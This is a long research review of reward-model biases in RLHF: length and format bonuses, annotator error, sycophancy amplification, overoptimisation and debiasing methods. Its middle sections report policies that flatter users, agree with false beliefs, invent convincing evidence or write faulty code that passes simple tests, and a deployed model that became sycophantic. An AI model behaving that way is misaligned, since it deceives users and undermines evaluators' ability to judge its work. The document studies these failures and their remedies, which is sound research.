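If labels were the only source of bias, a reward model's preferences would match the patterns in its training data. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough check on two models. The match is good for FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow dataset. Bold text, lists, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure" were more common in the chosen responses, and FsfairX favoured all of them in controlled tests. Emojis and exclamation marks were slightly less common in the chosen responses, and FsfairX disfavoured both.

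The biases of Zephyr, a model trained on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimisation, match its training data poorly. Zhang and colleagues say that its biases towards exclamation marks and links are consistent with that data, but this is true only for links. Exclamation marks were less common in the chosen responses (22.5%) than in the rejected ones (24.0%), yet Zephyr favoured them 72% of the time. It also disfavoured bold text and emojis, which were slightly more common in the chosen responses. These differences are small, and Zephyr's implicit reward may behave differently from an ordinary reward model, so this is weak evidence against the labels being the source of the biases. But it does show that counting features in the training data is not enough to predict a model's biases.

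The bias could also come from the starting model. Liu and colleagues built their reward models from chat models already aligned with human preferences, which may have acquired a bias toward long answers during that earlier training. That bias would be absent from the Skywork labels, but it could still come from annotators, since the preferences of people or AI judges shaped the chat models. Comparing a reward model built from a chat model with one built from the same model before alignment would help separate bias inherited from the chat model from bias learned from the Skywork labels.

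Simplicity bias could also explain some of the difference between the reward models' preference for length and people's, but Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only finished models, so they couldn't observe this bias.

AI annotators probably explain more of the bias than human annotators do. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. Counting ties as half, it preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with an emoji 86.8%, and the one with an affirmative opening 88.8%. An emoji is unlikely to improve so many answers. A developer who labels data with such a judge can create a strong bias without any human mistake.

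The instructions given to an AI judge can also add bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. They turned each value into scoring criteria and used the judge's scores to train 3-billion-parameter language models. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement with users was 2.95 percentage points more common in models trained with criteria that emphasised these values than in models trained with criteria that suppressed them. The effect is small given that the researchers deliberately looked for troublesome values. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

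Finally, the people in the test may not have judged like the people who label training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants could judge at most three pairs per study, had to justify each choice, and received $1 for work the researchers estimated would take three to four minutes. Annotators working through hundreds of pairs may rely more on length. If so, a reward model could be more biased than the test panel and still reproduce its own annotators' choices accurately. Annotator error would produce this pattern, but that explanation can apply directly to only a small part of the Skywork models' training data.

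### Unstable labels are not always biased labels

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in annotators' ratings, though their results may not settle how much human error there is. In PRISM, a typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the similar exchanges they had rated. In PluriHarms, the figure was 37%. So the inconsistency is not confined to a few careless people, and neither demographic nor psychological characteristics predicted it well.

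One study examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. It attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference, 14 to preferences the annotator constructed on the spot, four to problems such as misreading the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because the study selected cases with large differences, these proportions don't describe ratings in general.

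This kind of instability can't by itself explain a preference for length, because random scores don't favour either response. The scores would have to vary with a visible feature of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example of sensitivity to wording: one person rated two differently phrased requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harm. But they didn't test whether this sensitivity favours longer or better formatted responses.

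Ghafouri and colleagues treat the lower harm ratings from less consistent annotators as evidence of directional bias, but the scale may partly explain the pattern. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whereas someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary by 50 points either way. The annotators also rated single items, and such ratings may be less stable than choices between two responses. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

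Researchers could estimate how much annotators' hurried judgement adds to a reward model's length bonus by training two reward models from the same starting point, one on hurried labels and one on careful labels for the same pairs, and comparing their bonuses on rewritten pairs. Any bonus that remained after careful labelling would come from real preferences, errors that extra time didn't fix, the starting model, or the way the reward model learns. Training a third reward model on an AI judge's labels for the same pairs would show how much bias the judge adds.

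## What happens when a policy is optimised against a biased reward?

A slight preference for length can make a policy's responses much longer. Raters who pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time teach the reward model a bonus of 0.405. Suppose the reward model adds this bonus for every 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose also that the reference model's responses to a prompt are equally good, and that their lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50.

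The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If response length is normally distributed under the reference model and r rises linearly with length, then length under the optimal policy is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is 0.405/β standard deviations higher. The KL divergence from the reference model is half the square of 0.405/β.

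| β | Mean length in tokens | Increase in standard deviations | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 301 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 402 | 4.05 | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 605 | 8.1 | 32.8 |

At β = 0.1, the average response doubles in length, gaining about 202 tokens, but gets no better.

Half of the new policy's responses exceed 402 tokens, but only about one in 39,000 of the reference model's responses does, so raters who labelled 20,000 pairs of the reference model's responses would have seen roughly one that long. The reward model is therefore extrapolating when it assigns a bonus at 400 tokens, and the labels provide almost no evidence about whether raters would still favour the longer answer there.

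If the bonus stops growing at 300 tokens, the mean length at β = 0.1 rises by only about 100 tokens, with a KL divergence of 2.4 nats. Lowering β further has little effect because responses longer than 300 tokens earn no extra bonus. The mean can't exceed about 319 tokens however small β is, whereas the linear bonus sets no such limit. How a reward model scores responses unlike any in its training data can therefore matter as much as the size of the bias it learned from raters.

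Best-of-N sampling, where a developer draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, produces a smaller shift. If length alone determined the score, the best of 16 responses would be about 88 tokens longer than average. Matching the shift at β = 0.1 would take more than 20,000 samples per prompt.

### When does optimisation increase a feature?

The same mechanism applies to features that don't follow a normal distribution, such as the bold text and lists that Zhang and colleagues' policies picked up. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a general formula. Let g measure how much of a feature a response has. Moving from the reference model to the optimal policy changes the average of g by

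Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average E are both taken over the reference model's responses to the prompt. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the penalty strength used here.) The feature becomes more common if responses that have it tend to have a higher e^(r/β), and less common if they tend to have a lower one.

The paper applies this to sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Here g is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. The change in the rate of agreement is then

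p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀].

If the reference model agrees with the user 20% of the time and agreement earns a constant bonus of 0.405, the optimal policy agrees 36% of the time at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.1. According to the paper, the effect nearly vanishes when the reference model almost always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But the effect can still matter under strong optimisation. At β = 0.1, the same bonus raises an agreement rate of 0.1% to 5.4%.

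When optimisation is weak, the change in how often the policy agrees is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. When it is strong, that gap can predict the wrong direction, because e^(r/β) gives the few responses with the highest rewards much more weight. The paper constructs a case in which every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while correcting responses have a reward of 0 except for a rare few with a much higher one. If those few are 1% of the correcting responses and have a reward of 5, and the reference model agrees half the time, the policy agrees 60% of the time at β = 2 but only 3% of the time at β = 0.5. The reverse is also possible, so a reward model that favours corrections on average can still make a strongly optimised policy more sycophantic.

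For best-of-N sampling, the change is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. With N = 16, a response of median reward has about one 33,000th of the weight of the best possible one.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The paper then derives the reward gap from raters' choices in mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters' preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can give each response any score, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response.

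The gap can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would make agreement a little less common.

If preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, the theorem guarantees a positive gap only when the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting raters' preferences on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 5 percentage points, this threshold is 0.56, the log-odds of a 64% preference. A milder bias may still carry over to the reward, but this isn't guaranteed. In one of the paper's examples, with four responses, the average log-odds favour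 agreement by 0.316, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.066.

The paper suggests two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel better even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception. Preferring an answer because of a shared misconception is plainly a labelling error by the standard of careful judgement. This error should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, so the paper conjectures, without testing it, that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic policies than labels from independent raters.

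### How often do real reward models favour agreement?

The researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

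On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. A policy trained on these reward models would therefore have an incentive to confirm the user's mistake on those prompts.

Differences in style may partly explain these figures. The instruction to agree might have produced warmer or more assertive responses, and the researchers didn't control for length or intensity of sentiment. They also didn't measure how raters had judged mixed pairs in the reward models' training data. The link between raters' bias and the reward gap therefore depends on the theorem, and the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from labelling errors.

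The researchers also tested whether the reward's preferences carry over to behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether the average reward favoured agreement or correction, then used best-of-N sampling on responses from a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. We would expect this from the theory, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the responses. Still, the result shows that the average reward gap between agreement and correction, measured on one model's responses, can predict how selection changes another's. In a separate pair of open-source models, the one trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

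The paper derives a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents any increase in agreement is

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀)).

If the only difference between the two groups is a constant bonus, λ equals that bonus. The resulting policy agrees no more often than the reference model. Among all policies that meet this condition, it is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The researchers didn't train a policy with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. In practice, a developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the reference model already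 had.

### When a higher reward means lower quality

So far, the extra length has been useless but harmless. Suppose instead that readers mind a little extra text only slightly but dislike a lot of it. The true reward of a response is then its quality minus 0.1 times the square of its distance from 200 tokens, measured in standard deviations. Let quality vary independently of length with a standard deviation of 0.4. The reward model has learned quality correctly, but it still adds the length bonus and has not learned that very long responses are bad, because raters hardly ever saw one. With these invented numbers, the optimal policy changes the two rewards as follows:

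| β | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.32 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | +0.65 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | +1.62 | +0.39 |
| 0.1 | +3.24 | −0.04 |
| 0.05 | +6.48 | −3.36 |

The policy improves until β is about 0.2, after which the harm from length outweighs the gains in quality. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that reward will think the policy is steadily improving.

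This is overoptimisation, and the best-known measurements of it come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It supplied the labels for training other reward models, and then scored the policies trained on them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

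R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve rises, peaks and falls. By this formula, the policy is back at its original quality once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct preference optimisation and related methods. The study measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only problem.

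Researchers know less about the effect of more preference data. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they didn't find an explicit scaling law for it. Their experiments also can't show what more data does to a bias that raters share, because the gold model that scored the policies had also provided the labels. Any bias in that model would be treated as correct in both the labels and the scores. If raters who prefer longer answers filled both roles, a policy that exploited that preference would seem to improve.

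### Policies that mislead their evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to separate what evaluators approve of from what is correct. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and the evaluators, 10 students who knew Python, had ten minutes to test it.

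The question-answering models trained on one of two reward models, which had learned either from human judgements of similar arguments or from Chatbot Arena preferences. Programs earned reward by passing the two easiest available tests, rather than from a reward model learned from people. These tests imitated how evaluators in a pilot study had checked code.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
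|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier set of mistakes can't explain the increase. Evaluators spent the same amount of time or slightly more on the new outputs. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

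Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the question-answering model received passages so heavily cut that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received no passage at all. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not measure whether it had. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, using a newer model that reasoned step by step and received the full passage, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

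Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. When they kept the newer model but restored the missing context, accuracy stayed near chance, without the fall seen in the original setup. The missing context therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but not all of the difference between the two studies. The programming experiment also truncated about a third of the prompts, though they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that experiment's effect.

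*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates people who lack the time to check a long source. The second argument has some force. A reward model that can't see the passage is in much the same position as a rater who can't judge which password algorithm is safer, because both have to go by how convincing the answer looks. The results therefore suggest what can happen when the reward can't detect correctness, but they are poor evidence of how often that condition arises in ordinary training, especially since the policy couldn't see most of the evidence either.

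### Policies that shape their own preference data

Developers often collect comparisons between responses from the model they intend to train. A habit of that model can then enter the reward through the data, even if raters make no mistakes.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model they had trained to include the word "AI" in its better responses and omit it from its worse ones. The model did this mainly when the prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers kept the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Only the chosen response contained the keyword in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%. A human survey gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

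When two responses differed in little besides whether they contained the keyword, GPT-4.1 picked the one without it 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices scored the version with the keyword higher in 77% of similar pairs. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation each raised the share of the policy's responses containing the keyword from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%.

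The labels could all have been correct, since the chosen responses really were better, so a biased reward isn't proof of biased raters.

The researchers also tried four public reward models that had not been trained on this data and that gave lower scores to responses with the keyword in matched pairs. Best-of-N sampling still made the word more common, because the better responses tended to contain it. The covariance formula predicts this, since a feature can become more common merely by occurring alongside something that the reward model scores highly. When the researchers made responses with and without the word about equally good, the increase disappeared.

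To isolate the effect of the reward, they used the biased preference data to train two other language models that had no such pattern. The share of responses containing the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases were much smaller than the one in the original policy, where the word was correlated with quality. They also added biased pairs to ordinary preference data until the biased pairs made up 5% of the total. Best-of-N sampling still amplified the keyword about as much as it had with the fully biased data.

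Repeating data collection and training eventually weakened the bias. After several rounds, nearly all the new responses contained the keyword, so it no longer distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one. By the fifth round the increase was much slower, but so was the improvement in quality. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the keyword to quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

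### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

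Before the release, most offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive signals from users. So the feedback used to approve the model had much the same weakness as one of the rewards used to train it.

The case is weaker evidence about errors by paid raters. A thumbs-up is a user's reaction to a single answer, usually to their own question, whereas a paid rater typically compares two answers to someone else's. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward. It also didn't say how much of its primary reward came from human comparisons. If much of it did, those comparisons may have been restraining sycophancy.

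The accounts also don't show that the users' ratings were mistakes, because some people may have wanted reassurance. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to the standard of careful judgement, but it didn't report how many ratings would have changed.

### Can a developer simply optimise less?

A stronger KL penalty reduces the damage in the length example, but it also reduces the benefit of training. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the increase in length from 202 tokens to 40. In the example where quality also varies, it cuts the gain in quality from 1.6 to 0.32. Both fall to a fifth because the penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change adds length or improves quality.

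In real training, a small KL budget might give length a larger share of the change than the example suggests. The 2024 study of direct preference optimisation found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

Early stopping, which here means ending the policy's training while the learned reward is still rising, has a similar effect. In the earlier table, a developer would want to stop at the policy shown for β = 0.2, where the true reward is close to its peak. Finding that point requires a measure of quality without the same bias. If the raters who favoured length also evaluate the policy, they may keep approving of longer responses after careful judges would have stopped doing so.

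Reward ensembles use several reward models instead of one. A developer can average their scores, or take the lowest so that a response scores well only if every model rates it highly. This counters errors that differ between models, such as quirks from their random starting weights, but does little about a bias in the labels they all learned from.

Suppose five reward models learn length bonuses that vary around 0.405 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging their scores leaves a bonus of about 0.405. Taking the lowest score reduces it to about 0.29, so at β = 0.1 the policy's responses grow by about 144 tokens instead of 202. Taking the lowest score helps less when the models are trained on more data, because their bonuses differ less. If each model learns the bonus from its own sample of 100,000 pairs of equally good responses, the standard deviation is about 0.0065. The lowest of the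 five bonuses is then about 0.397, and responses grow by 199 tokens.

An ensemble may help more with very long responses. The labels provide so little information about 400-token answers that the ensemble's members might extrapolate differently, and the lowest score would then be the most conservative estimate. But similar models trained on the same pairs may extrapolate similarly.

Hahm and colleagues tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models that share a starting point and learn from the same preferences with different training settings. The keyword still spread to every response, and it spread faster than with the two other specialised reward models they tested. Those two held the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of responses, but their policies also improved less. WARM merges its members into a single model, so the result doesn't show how an ensemble that penalises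 disagreement would have performed.

Such an ensemble would need members that score the biased feature differently. A developer could train some of them on labels from experts who had time to check the substance, as long as those experts didn't share the raters' bias.

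## What removes a learned bias, and how can one tell that it is gone?

To remove a reward model's bonus for length, a developer needs information that the raters' choices don't contain. Noise-robust losses add at most an assumed rate of flipped labels. Other remedies range from relabelling, which adds a careful person's judgement of each pair, to a length penalty, which adds only the developer's decision that length shouldn't count. Developers who add less information have to assume more, usually that the feature has no value of its own.

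### Better labels

Experts, or the original raters with more time, can judge some of the pairs again. That way, nobody has to decide in advance whether length makes an answer better. If careful judges still choose the checklist about sleep, the reward for the checklist stays.

Mixing the new labels in with the old ones removes little of the bias. Suppose hurried raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time and careful judges choose it 50% of the time. If careful labels replace a random tenth of the hurried ones, the recorded preference falls to 59% and the length bonus falls from 0.41 to 0.36. The careful labels are more useful for estimating the error, which the developer can then subtract from the reward. The 400 expert labels that were enough to detect the bias in an earlier example would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 for the excess bonus.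 Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 6,100 labels. A single subtraction also assumes that the error is the same on every pair, so the developer needs separate estimates for pairs whose substance is hard to judge.

Experts may not agree on what the careful judgement is. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists scored the same mental-health responses using the same guide. The reliability of a single rater was 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that their consistent differences came from incompatible clinical approaches, not carelessness. Relabelling by one such expert could replace the crowd's bias with the bias of that expert's clinical approach.

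A cheaper option is to show raters only pairs that match in length and format, so that neither feature can sway them. But matched pairs provide no evidence about whether length should affect the reward, even if length has real value. Adding any function of length to the reward changes both scores in a matched pair equally, so the training loss stays the same. A reward model can therefore keep any length bonus it inherited from its starting model, and a policy trained on it can still earn that bonus by writing more. Raters may also turn to another cue, such as a confident tone, since matching makes the substance no easier to judge.

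### Checking the raters' condition

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes auditing the conditions in which people label. The hypothesis is that prolonged strain shifts raters' preferences in the same direction, for instance towards responses that immediately validate the user's feelings. After controlling for changes in topic, in the model being rated and in the instructions, the audit checks whether preferences drift during a session, or shift across many raters at once when the share of distressing prompts changes.

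The paper uses invented figures to illustrate how large the effect could be. If a fifth of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then learns a bonus of 0.12 for that kind of response. Shared working conditions also make such a shift harder to measure. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample is about as informative as 48 independent raters.

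The same approach could reveal errors that favour longer responses. Suppose raters receive pairs in random order and choose the longer response 55% of the time at the start of a shift and 65% at the end. A stable preference for length would not produce that change. This test allows for length having some value, but it would miss an error that stayed constant all day.

The paper proposes a protocol for the audit and plans a pilot study, but has no results yet. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference labelling. The pilot would compare three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It would not test whether the raters' condition caused any differences, which would require controlled experiments or rater records that companies keep private.

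### Counterfactual pairs and separate heads

Developers can also add information in training by rewriting responses. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 pairs from the RLHFlow dataset in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing a detail or substituting different information.

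A reference reward model then scored the originals and the rewrites. In some comparisons, it preferred a long response A to a short response B, but preferred B once A had been cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons reversed in this way, and about 47% of pairs met this criterion. For those pairs, they trained new reward models to prefer B to the shortened A, and A to a worse response of the same length. This gave 412,286 training pairs.

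The method assumes that a response can be divided into content and length, that a rewrite can change one without the other, and that any preference between equally long responses reflects content. The last assumption is doubtful because the reference reward model supplies the label in favour of B. If that model scores B higher for its confident tone, the new pair rewards confidence. The second assumption can fail when the extra length is useful. If shortening A removed a useful step, B may be better than the shortened version but not the original.

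Both responses in each training pair are also about equally long, so a fixed length bonus largely cancels, as it does in any matched pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues countered bias more directly by retraining on pairs in which the rejected response contained the added feature. Training on equal-length pairs may still weaken the length bonus by changing the network more broadly, and the results fit that explanation. Kim and colleagues tested reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original model agreed with people 24.9% of the time. Retraining all its weights raised this to 49.3%, but training only a small set of added weights left it at 24.8%.

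An accuracy of 49.3% suggests that the model no longer favours length, but random guessing would give about the same accuracy. All five reward models in the study also averaged between 48.6% and 50.6% on the first version of RewardBench, a general test of reward models on which random guessing between two responses scores 50%. The retrained reward model nevertheless produced a better policy. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, a policy trained on the original reward model won 28.5% of comparisons, and one trained on the retrained reward model won 32.6% with responses about half as long. After an adjustment for length, the win rates were 19.0% and 37.2%. A reward model that scores near chance seems unlikely to produce this improvement, unless the benchmarks differ greatly from the responses it scored during policy training.

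ODIN, an older method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the reward model's structure. It uses two output heads, small layers that each produce a score, to try to separate quality from length. Requiring the quality score to be unrelated to length also removes any part of quality that tends to come with longer answers. When Kim and colleagues trained a policy with their own version of ODIN, the policy's responses were half as long as before reinforcement learning, but its win rate fell from 25.7% to 11.3%. This is weak evidence against ODIN, because Kim and colleagues were testing a rival method and rebuilt ODIN on a smaller model than the original.

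### Removing a direction from a trained reward model

*One Bias After Another* corrects reward models after training. To find how a model represents length, the researchers took correct answers to school mathematics problems and made a wordy version of each. They averaged the model's internal state over the wordy answers, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gives a direction p. They then replaced the internal state h of every new response with

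h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along p. If the layer that turns h into a reward is linear, with weights w, the operation subtracts α(w·p)(p·h) from the reward. It therefore works like a length penalty based on the network's internal signal for length instead of a word count. The outside information is a small set of examples that differ in the feature but are equally correct.

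How much full removal harms the reward model depends on which other features overlap with p. Suppose being correct adds 1 to the reward, the overlap between the correctness direction and p is 0.6, and w·p is 0.4. Full removal then reduces the reward for correctness to 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the overlap were complete, removal would eliminate the reward for correctness.

The researchers tested five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. One is from AllenAI and is also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a much earlier language model.

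All five reward models showed a length bias on the mathematics problems. The DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers, while several newer models penalised wordiness enough to score wrong answers above wordy correct ones. Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of bias. In a further test, each model chose the best of 64 responses to general prompts. Removing a length direction estimated from similar prompts lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length, among responses to the same prompt, from 0.10 to 0.04. It also raised the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five models.

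Average accuracy on the newer RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper describes this as no significant degradation, but its statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of 5 points or more.

Linear removal also worked for the bias against hedging. Before the correction, all five models preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure", and hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterwards, they preferred the blunt version on questions they could answer and the hedged version on questions they couldn't. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list. The paper labels this position bias "low-complexity", but removal significantly reduced it in only three models.

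A test with confidence ratings shows what happens when the feature has some value. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how strongly a reward model's preferred rating correlated with whether the model could identify the right answer. They then removed the directions for these ratings at half and full strength.

| Reward model | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
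|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but eliminated most of it for the two Llama models, whose preference for confidence had contained useful information. The right strength of removal therefore differs between models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

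Sycophancy was hard to remove. The researchers used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models endorsed it between 24% (Skywork on Qwen3-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. When the user suggested the right answer, the models endorsed it between 60% and 99.6% of the time. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce the harmful agreement without reducing the helpful kind or causing other losses. This would be expected if the models use much the same signal for both kinds of agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer. The agreement penalty in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* avoids the problem by applying only when the user is wrong.

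The paper also classes sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as resistant, but the evidence for this is less direct. The researchers measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with others, and found correlations with the reward of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for individual models. These correlations could arise without a bias toward style, because a model with a recognisable style may also write better answers.

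### When a length penalty makes answers overconfident

Even if a correction works on its target, the policy may change in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses the term in its title for cases where correcting for one feature shifts optimisation towards another feature correlated with it. The paper demonstrates this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and the Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed.

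| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

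The reason for the damage is less certain. Deleting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer, and *One Bias After Another* found that this same reward model prefers blunt answers even when they are wrong, so the reward and the penalty both favour dropping "I'm not entirely sure". But a shorter answer also leaves less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy without any shift towards confidence. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

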